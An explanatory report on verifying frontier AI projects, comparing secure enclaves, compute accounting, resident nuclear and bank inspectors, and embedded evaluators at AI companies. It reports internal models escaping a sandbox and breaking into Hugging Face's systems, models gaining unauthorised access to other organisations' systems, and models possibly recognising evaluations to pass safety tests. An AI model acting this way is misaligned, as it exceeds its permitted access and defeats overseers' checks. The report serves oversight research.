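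Outsiders have also used remote sessions to examine production systems. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for studying private data, enabled outside researchers to examine the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion. The researchers sent questions as code, and the companies returned approved results without handing over the underlying data. The evaluators who began working inside AI companies in 2026 also use the companies' own systems.

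A secure enclave is closer to an information barrier. It is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. It issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The developer can send in an encrypted model and the inspectors can send in encrypted test questions. Only the agreed result comes out, so neither side sees what the other sent in.

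OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a small trial of this, using a small public model and public questions in place of the real secrets. The procedure worked, but the trial did not show that it would work for a frontier model spread across many chips. Companies already use enclaves to protect customers' data. Apple, for example, runs some of its AI services on protected servers and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.

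Enclaves are especially vulnerable when the inspected party owns the building. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker had to connect a device to the server's memory. A cloud customer may accept that risk because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own machines, but a project that wanted to deceive inspectors would have both the reason and the access. Inspectors would also need seals, cameras or regular hardware checks.

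With cryptographic proofs, inspectors don't need to trust a chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the project shows that it performed a stated calculation correctly on data with a known fingerprint, without revealing the data. These proofs are slow to produce. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Kaizen, another system, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million parameters. A model the size of Kimi K3 has 280,000 times as many, so if the time grew in proportion, one step would take about eight years. Better methods and many machines would shorten this greatly, but nobody is publicly known to have proved the full training of a frontier model this way.

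| Method | What the inspectors take away | Use on production systems |
|---|---|---|
| Clean room | What they remember, and any notes the host has approved | Yes, for example on Huawei's source code |
| Monitored session | Approved results, with a record of every request | Yes, on recommendation systems and inside some AI companies |
| Secure enclave | Only an agreed result | Yes, for customers' privacy; only a small trial is publicly known for testing an AI developer's model against secret questions |
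| Zero-knowledge proof | Only proof that a stated calculation is correct | None publicly known for frontier training |

The two methods that reveal least can answer only questions that someone has defined precisely. An enclave can report whether a model passed a test, but people who can read the evidence and ask new questions have to judge whether the test was sensible and whether a safety case overlooks something important. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence for audits of AI companies, the highest of which would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. They also recommend that an audit's conclusions expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which may happen within days or weeks for an AI system.

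### What inspectors could count instead of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors can track physical material. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, a plant can't copy either, and a missing kilogram leaves a gap in the accounts. AI has no equivalent, because a project can copy a model's weights without changing the original, and no agreed quantity of anything makes a model dangerous.

Most proposals measure computing power, because large training runs need many specialised chips. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set amount of computation. A joint body would compare tamper-evident records from data centres with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if the two did not match. Each side would have warning of what the other was training, but the agreement would not limit how capable the models could become. Scher and colleagues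 drafted a stricter treaty for MIRI in 2025. It would require countries to move any cluster more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a monitored site, and to ban training above 10²⁴ operations.

| What inspectors count | What it shows | How a project could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, by serial number | How much computing the site could do | Keeping chips at an undeclared site |
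| Electricity | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Describing forbidden work as permitted work |
| Operations in each training run | How large the run is | Splitting it between sites or companies |
| Speed of the connections between chips | Whether the chips could train a large model together | Using training methods that need less communication |
| Computation spent running models | How much the project uses its AI internally | Labelling internal research as customer service |

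Each measure has gaps, but evading all of them together would be hard. If inspectors know how many chips a site has and how much power they use, they can check that the declared work accounts for nearly all the work the chips could have done, much as inspectors at a plutonium plant check the balance of material. Suppose the chips could have done 100 units of work in a month, and the project's records show 55 for customers, 25 for training and 5 for maintenance. Inspectors should ask about the remaining 15, which might be idle time or an undeclared run.

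Inspectors would have to make their requests quickly. California defines a frontier model partly by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips could reach that figure in about 29 days. An inspectorate that visited every three months could miss the whole run, and by the time it found the records, the project might have copied the model to other sites. Daley therefore recommends checks during training and a rapid procedure for challenges.

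The threshold would also become outdated. If better methods kept halving the necessary computation about every eight months, a project could reach the same performance after two years with one eighth of the computation. A run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would then match one at a limit of 10²⁶ while falling below that limit. Critics want to cut the IAEA's plutonium threshold by about the same factor, but decades of dispute over it have not made safeguards useless. An AI threshold could lose most of its meaning while members were still debating it.

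Models can also improve without a new training run, for example by using more computation on each answer. Inspectors who tracked only training would miss this. Daley accepts that computing power is a warning sign and not a measure of capability, and expects inspectors will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

The parties could test their methods before they agree on a treaty. An international group of seismologists and other scientists spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, and governments later adopted many of them for the comprehensive test ban. Daley proposes joint exercises for AI, on a much shorter timetable, to measure what each method detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. A dominant project's members could use the results to update the thresholds, perhaps every six months. Updates should not require unanimity, because a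 member that benefited from an outdated threshold could then block the change.

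## Resident inspectors in nuclear plants, banks and missile factories

Inspectors who visit every three months can miss a training run that lasts one month. Inspectors permanently on site would be more likely to notice it, because they would know how the chips were normally used and could ask about a change the same day.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, keeps inspectors at every operating plant. A staff paper from NRC (1999) lists their three main functions as inspecting directly, responding early to events and knowing the state of the plant. A visitor who watches a technician change a filter sees ordinary maintenance, but a resident may know that it is the third change that week. Employees can mention a worry to a resident in the corridor, which takes less courage than filing a complaint. Residents can also turn up on a Sunday night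 without giving managers time to prepare. After an accident, they can respond before a visiting team arrives, because they already have passes and know the layout.

Resident inspection is expensive. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time people, even before allowing for leave. Residents also learn secrets unrelated to their task, and they still know them when they go home. Because they rely on the same few managers for explanations year after year, they may come to trust those managers too easily.

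### Nuclear plants

The NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974, and 20 were at plants in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The NRC had wanted 49 residents in place by the end of that September but had only 40, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident. It then planned to have 157 within a year, and by 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors.

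A federal regulation, reproduced in the NRC's *Inspections* (2014), gives resident inspectors their access to nuclear plants. The operator must provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them, and "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual in force since July, assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. NRC staff must also inspect each site for at least 50 hours a year at night, at weekends or on holidays, on a schedule the operator can't predict. That minimum covers less than 1% of the year's nights, weekends and holidays, so any deterrent effect comes from the unpredictable timing.

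Residents report to a regional office, which can send specialists. They cannot close a plant themselves, but the NRC can fine the operator or order a shutdown. In the 28 years to 2004, it ordered one operating plant to shut down, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The plant was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC ordered shut in 1987 after inspectors found control room staff asleep.

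To protect residents' objectivity, the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and limits how long they may stay at a plant. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commissioners raised the limit from seven years to ten in September 2025 because they could not fill the posts. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed that year, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). The longer limit therefore reflects a shortage of inspectors and is not evidence that ten years is safe.

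### Large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own them. At the largest banks, both keep teams of examiners year-round. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 people on site at JPMorgan Chase, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had roughly 40 more. The examiners divide the work by subject, such as lending, trading and computer systems.

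Federal banking law lets OCC examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Charnock and colleagues list this law among the precedents for placing evaluators inside AI companies, a comparison Anthropic has also made. Examiners read internal risk reports and board papers, meet managers and test samples of loans. A bank can show them its lawyers' advice without losing the right to keep that advice from others in court. Without a similar rule, an AI company might use legal privilege as a reason to withhold an incident report.

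An examiner-in-charge leads the OCC team at each bank and reports to the agency's large-bank supervisors in Washington. The lead examiner generally leaves the post after five years. The team reports its findings to the bank's management and board, but the public does not see them or the bank's overall rating. Examiners can tell a bank to correct a problem, and the agency can back them by ordering the bank to stop a practice, fining it or removing executives. The OCC can also close a failing national bank.

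These are broad powers, but examiners have to know where to use them. In 2012 a JPMorgan investment unit lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left the unit's results out of its regular reports to the OCC for several months, and that the examiners had not noticed. Even when supervisors find problems, they may act too slowly, as they did before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

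### Missile factories at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The treaty therefore gave each side the right to keep up to 30 monitors at one of the other's factories for 13 years. American monitors arrived at Votkinsk in July 1988. Soviet monitors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

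The monitors had much narrower rights than bank examiners. They watched the factory's fence and exits but could not enter the workshops. They could travel up to 50 km from the site, with the host's permission and an escort. The treaty did not limit how long a monitor could serve. Each government chose its monitors from a list of up to 200 names that it had given the other side.

Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to leave Votkinsk through a monitored exit. The monitors measured and weighed it with sensors and scales, and compared the results with what the factory had declared. If the vehicle held a missile in its launch canister, they measured the canister. Up to eight times a year, they could also make the factory open a canister to show them the missile.

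That left most canisters shut, and an SS-20 could fit inside a canister made for an SS-25. The Americans therefore installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that imaged agreed sections of a closed canister so that monitors could measure the missile stages inside. When it was ready in early 1990, Soviet officials objected that the two sides had not settled how to operate it and worried that the images would reveal more about the SS-25 than the treaty allowed. In March they sent missiles out of the factory without scanning them.

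The American monitors protested, but they had no power to stop a train. They reported to the On-Site Inspection Agency, part of the Defense Department, and only their government could take up the dispute with Moscow. The two governments agreed on procedures within weeks, and the scanning began. The monitors stayed until their right to inspect expired in 2001.

The foreign inspectors had to answer only one question about each shipment, which helps explain how they could live beside a missile factory for 13 years without learning how it built its missiles. The dispute over CargoScan shows why the parties should agree, before installing an instrument, on what it may record.

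### How inspectors missed the hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place, but boric acid, which the plant adds to its cooling water, had leaked through the crack and eaten a hole the size of a pineapple. Only a stainless steel lining three sixteenths of an inch thick, which was never meant to hold the pressure, had kept the water in. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

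The NRC had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant throughout the four or more years in which the hole in the reactor vessel head grew. GAO and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* both describe the signs that were visible to the inspectors.

| Sign | Normal level | From 1998 | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaking from an unknown source | About 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | A faulty valve, then leaking joints above the vessel |
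| Boric acid clogging the air coolers | Seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings by May 2001 | The same |
| Boric acid clogging the radiation monitors' filters | Replaced monthly | Replaced as often as daily | The same |
| Rust on those filters | None reported | From May 1999 | Unknown, to be investigated at the next refuelling |

The company had inspected the joints in 1999 and found no leak, but many of its staff continued to blame the joints. The NRC's limit for leaks of unknown origin was one gallon a minute, and the plant stayed below it. But the rules allowed no leak from the vessel and required a shutdown within 36 hours if anyone found one. Whether the plant could keep running therefore depended on where the water was coming from, and the inspectors did not pursue that question.

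The inspectors discussed the leakage in five consecutive inspection reports in 1999. In April 2000 a new oversight system limited reports to issues of more than minor significance, and the leak no longer appeared in them. When the plant shut down to refuel that spring, the senior resident inspector learned of boric acid deposits on the vessel but didn't follow up or tell a supervisor, expecting the company to clean them off. The company didn't finish the cleaning, although its records indicated that it had.

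Some NRC staff knew of tests in which a leak of this kind could dissolve steel at up to four inches a year. At that rate, acid would get through the vessel's lid in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuelling shutdowns. The resident inspectors did not know this, and they reported too little for a specialist to recognise the danger. Their supervisor in the regional office noted the clogged coolers and filters in a daily logbook for about three years, but senior managers hardly remembered the subject. The regional office was short of staff and preoccupied with plants it considered worse.

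The last chance to catch the problem early came in August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up at another plant. The NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. The risk estimate behind this decision exceeded the level the agency normally accepted, and GAO's consultants found that even this estimate was too low. The NRC later calculated that the lining might have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

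The NRC's task force blamed FirstEnergy for neglecting safety, and the NRC and the industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks. It also found that the NRC had never put together what its own staff knew. GAO added that the NRC's high opinion of FirstEnergy had led it to inspect less and ask fewer questions. GAO recommended that the NRC look for early signs of declining safety in how operators ran their plants. The NRC refused, arguing that this would draw it into managing the plants, and said it had to rely heavily on operators for complete and accurate information.

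The residents could already go anywhere and read anything, so more access would not have helped. They lacked the expertise to interpret what they saw, and neither they nor their managers were suspicious enough to call in someone who had it.

### What would carry over to an AGI project

Different outsiders could place different kinds of resident inspectors in an AGI project. Monitors from a rival state could work at a data centre's gates, as at Votkinsk, counting the chips that go in and measuring the data that comes out. This would expose few secrets and could help to enforce a limit on hardware, but it would not show whether a model deceives its developers or whom it serves. To find that out, a regulator or the project's members would need inspectors with the same access as bank examiners and a similar range of specialities.

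Residents should also record small oddities and send them to specialists who track them over time. After the 1999 repair, Davis-Besse's leak was still at least two and a half times its normal level but at most a quarter of the limit. Suppose an AI project's internal models try to get around their access restrictions 6 times in one month, 11 times in the next and 24 times in the third, without doing any damage. A rule that requires reports only of harmful incidents would hide the trend. Specialist support is easy to cut because the residents are still visibly in place afterwards. In March 2026 the NRC reduced its routine inspection hours by an estimated 38% (NRC 2026). It kept at least two residents at every plant but expects fewer and smaller visits by regional teams.

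Rotating residents would be harder at a dominant AGI project than in the nuclear industry. NRC (2026) requires residents at US nuclear fuel facilities to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, which is meant to keep them objective. A dominant project has no equal to compare it with, but time at a smaller developer would still remind residents that other people do things differently. Staggered tours would help preserve knowledge of the site. If eight residents each stayed four years and two left every year, six would always have experience there.

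No resident in any of the three systems could stop the work alone. More than six months passed between the NRC's request for inspections and the shutdown of Davis-Besse, but an AI project might finish a large training run in one month. Residents at an AI project might need the power to pause a run for a few days while their superiors decide whether to extend the pause.

Nuclear plants differ from AI projects mainly in that they change slowly and their inspectors work from a written standard. The NRC gave reactors initial licenses of 40 years, so a limit on leaks could stay useful for decades. An AI project may change its models and their permissions every month, and nobody has settled how often a model may mislead its monitors before work has to stop. A resident inspector who finds something strange would first have to convince people who know the system better that it matters.

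The project could reduce this difficulty by writing down, before each major change, what it expects to happen and which results would make it stop. Residents could then hold it to that standard, and the authority that sent them could reject a standard that was too lax. The standard would still need frequent revision, and residents would have to treat it as a minimum. At Davis-Besse, inspectors took comfort from a reading because it was below the limit, when they should have worried about how it had changed.

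## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are independent assessors with access to an AI developer's systems, staff and documents. They began working inside AI companies in 2026, only at the companies' invitation, whereas a treaty gave American monitors the right to stay at Votkinsk and a law lets bank examiners work at JPMorgan. Before 2026, outside evaluators had mostly tested models remotely, through an interface the developer provided. They could see how a model behaved in a test, but not much about how the company used or supervised it.

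### How the practice arose

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Charnock and colleagues describe this pilot as the first embedded assessment.

The second assessment followed an accident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. The investigators could ask OpenAI's staff how they had compiled the records, and they requested more transcripts when the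 first set was too limited. But they could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting records to share with METR. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR's request for records led Anthropic to correct a count it had already published, although METR did not find the fourth case itself.

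In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. Under the proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

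Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, mentions the Accord and announces that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations in mid-November. Under an agreement reached in December, companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

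### What remains voluntary

Neither the state laws nor the EU code requires a developer to let evaluators work inside the company. Illinois will require a yearly audit, and the EU code calls for outside evaluators to help test models, but a company could probably satisfy both through short visits or remote work. The Accord's pledge, as Anthropic describes it, allows for either auditors or evaluators, and an auditor can do a lot without seeing an internal system in use.

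The companies choose their evaluators and decide how much to show them. Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough for the task, and objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that under a voluntary system, a company that invites evaluators in may suffer when they find something embarrassing, while a company that refuses avoids that risk. This could discourage the more careful companies from taking part. So far the leading companies have put some pressure on each other, since Altman's promise came soon after Amodei's. A dominant project would have no competitor's promise to match.

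According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Anthropic wants governments to support embedded evaluators and has set 15 December as the target date for a proposal on how they could do so, including on the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### Two arrangements compared

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before an assessment begins. OpenAI described its side of the comparison in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

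| Question | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: what may evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and alignment | Safety commitments, incidents, and the alignment of models and training, under Amodei's pledge | A scope agreed with each assessor |
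| Information: how do they gather it? | Same access to systems, staff and documents as employees doing similar work | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Whatever the agreed scope covers |
| Duration: how long do they stay? | Continuously | Ongoing, under the pledge | A first phase; earlier visits lasted six days and three weeks |
| Timing: when do they work? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | From October 2026, without waiting for an incident | Agreements announced in November 2026; the first visit followed an incident |
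| Terms: what rules apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance | Six METR employees, with company equipment and workspace | Separate agreements with four organisations |
| Disclosure: what can they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions | Their findings; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in preset categories | Their findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
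| Escalation: who hears of serious concerns? | A senior safety employee, then the board, then a government body if that fails | METR can publish a concern, but Anthropic decides how to respond | Assessors can publish a concern, but OpenAI decides how to respond |

Anthropic gave one team broad access, while OpenAI divided the work among several. This lets each organisation do what it knows best. Apollo, for example, tests whether models deceive people, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. But dividing the work by subject can hide connections. One assessor might notice that a model behaves badly in certain situations, and another might find that the monitoring doesn't cover those situations. Neither would know how serious the combination was unless they could share their findings. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's staff collectively had all the relevant facts, but nobody put them together.

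Access also doesn't guarantee good methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. She added that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

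### Who controls what evaluators publish

Evaluators gained more control over their reports during 2026. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could edit the draft, but METR approved the final text. The October terms removed Anthropic's veto over the embedded team's reports.

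The power to redact can still have much the same effect as a veto, because Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within one of the preset categories of sensitive information. A category as broad as "training methods" could cover almost any explanation of why a model is dangerous. An outside arbitrator could settle disagreements but would also have to learn the sensitive information.

Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it. Suppose an assessor finds in January that OpenAI's monitoring misses a kind of misbehaviour, but the report isn't published until April. If the company has replaced the model by then, it can truthfully reply that the report describes an old system. A fixed limit on delays would help, with an exception for flaws that the company is still repairing.

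Apollo has the right to say what it could not see. This is especially useful when an assessor works within an agreed scope, because readers may otherwise assume it looked everywhere and found nothing. If Apollo reported no sign of deception in the models it tested, readers would need to know whether it had seen the training records or only the finished models. Apollo can disclose such a gap without revealing anything in the records.

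Evaluators need a separate rule for handling what employees tell them. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to say more in informal conversation than through official channels, and perhaps to mention concerns they have not raised with management. An evaluator who quotes such a remark could expose the employee, even without naming them, if only three people work on the system. But if the evaluator must ignore everything said informally, the company loses one of the main benefits of having an evaluator on site. The evaluator can often use the remark as a lead and find the same fact in the company's logs, so that the report depends on the logs and not on the employee.

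### How a company can protect its secrets

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators on site can see more with less risk. Remote testing often requires a company to send access credentials over the internet, and thieves may steal them from the evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. On site, evaluators can use the company's own computers, and the company can log what they do and check their notes before they leave.

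Evaluators who learn a company's secrets could also take them to a competitor, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators may work for one. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might pose less of this risk than an employee who can join a competitor immediately.

Companies may worry more that an evaluator's notes would end up in court in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. Evaluators can promise to warn the company of any legal demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but they can't promise to keep evidence from a judge.

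One protection that Charnock and colleagues mention is an exit clause, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This would concede too much to developers, because a company that expected a bad report could leave to block it. If an exit clause is needed, it should cover only future work, and evaluators should be free to publish what they have already found.

### How much assurance an audit gives

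The label "independently assessed" could apply to a week of remote tests or to a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of confidence, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), that would distinguish such assessments. The lowest, AAL-1, involves audits of particular systems over a limited period. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company, rely less on what it tells them and check more often. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

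The six-day investigation at OpenAI was closer to the bottom of this scale, since the evaluators had a narrow question and relied on data that OpenAI selected. METR's ongoing access at Anthropic could support a higher level. But six people can't watch a whole company, and as long as Anthropic can refuse requests, METR can't rule out that the missing records would change its view.

A dominant project would need a higher level of auditing than today's companies do, because auditors would have no similar developer to compare it with and would have to check its figures against its own records.

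### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

In its first large study from inside a company, published on 5 November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters beyond Anthropic because a company whose models help build better models could gain a growing lead over everyone else.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The team was small by the standards of bank supervision. The OCC alone had about 26 times as many people at JPMorgan in 2012.

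The access was still exceptional for an AI company to grant. METR saw measurements from the main stages of training, forecasts for a future model and scores for unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR received more than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's recorded scores.

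METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers tasks where it is clear what counts as success. It doesn't show that models are improving as quickly at work that is hard to define or grade, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

Much of the published case relies on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Estimates vary widely.

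| What METR estimated | Central figure | Range or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace of improvement, compared with the earlier period | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's index score since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
| The same growth under other choices of method | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
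| Growth when the index includes other developers' models | 1.4 times | Two explanations are possible |
| Share of the acceleration caused by AI | About 80% | Substantial uncertainty |

The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 is the most awkward of these results. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tailors its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. A reader who is convinced by neither explanation might prefer an estimate well below two.

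The uncertainty would affect any government trying to prepare. Progress that took two years at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice the pace and eight months at three times. AP (2026) summarized the analysis in one sentence, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair account of the central estimate, but readers who saw only that figure would not know how much time might be left.

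The 80% figure is a guess about how much of the increase in pace AI caused. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Companies can also accelerate by buying more chips or hiring more people, and METR thinks such factors probably contributed in late 2025.

### What readers can check

Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

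Readers can check the scores of Anthropic's released models by testing the models themselves, and they can judge METR's reasoning about the index. They can also see scores for some internal models, but nobody outside can repeat those tests, and METR did not repeat them either. The internal models strengthen the case for a steady acceleration, and adding the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

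Readers are least able to check METR's conclusion about the future. METR saw no bottleneck or strong decline in returns that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A government deciding whether to intervene would want to know METR's reasoning. So would a rival, because an account of what does and doesn't hold back Anthropic's research would show it where to spend its money. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is therefore plausible, even though they also protect its commercial position.

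Full publication would not have settled the question either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. A second opinion would therefore be valuable. Anthropic could let another team of evaluators read the unredacted report, make its own estimate and publish only the number and its range. If the second team estimated 1.4, the public would learn that the evidence was weaker than METR thought, without competitors learning much.

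### METR's review of the misalignment risk

METR had already published a review on 20 October of a different part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the part that assesses the danger that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that hidden and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm in most of the cases it considers.

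Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models in July was low. But they believed this mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

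This makes the reassurance temporary. If a model is safe because it can't yet do much harm in secret, each more capable model weakens the argument. METR's November study suggests that Anthropic may be producing more capable models about twice as fast as before, so a conclusion about July's models could be out of date within months.

Several checks together can still make a weak case if they fail for the same reason. Suppose two tests would each miss 20% of seriously misaligned models. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, only 4% of such models would pass both. But if a model passes the first test by recognising that it is being tested, it may pass the second in the same way, and up to 20% could pass both. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

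Jurkovic and colleagues worked under weaker terms than the embedded team. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments. Even this limited access was useful, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

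In its May review of the February report, METR had likewise accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence for it. If the only published result in each case had been "METR agrees that the risk is low", readers would have missed the more useful half of the finding, which was that METR had not accepted the evidence.

### Does OpenAI's arrangement match its pledge?

OpenAI's agreements arguably fall short of what Altman promised. An employee who notices something odd in a neighbouring project can usually ask about it, but an assessor may not be allowed to look beyond an agreed scope. OpenAI also helps set that scope, and it may not know where its own problems are. Someone planning an assessment before July might not have included the sandbox from which the models escaped.

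OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, which implies that wider access may follow. It can also point out that four organisations will publish their findings independently, while Anthropic began with employee-like access for only one. Employee-like access also doesn't have to mean access to everything, since most employees of an AI company can't open every file. Charnock and colleagues themselves recommend limiting evaluators to the access that comparable staff have.

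Narrow assessments can also find faults. According to METR's list of publications, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in October reported several new vulnerabilities. But they knew in advance which system to examine, and such a visit is less likely to discover a danger that neither the evaluators nor the company had thought of.

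The fairest test of OpenAI's pledge will be how it responds when assessors ask for something outside their scope. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer grant any additional request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluators. If OpenAI follows that rule and the assessors can publish the number of refusals, they will be able to extend their access beyond the initial scope. Refusals without explanation would leave them with far less than employee-like access.

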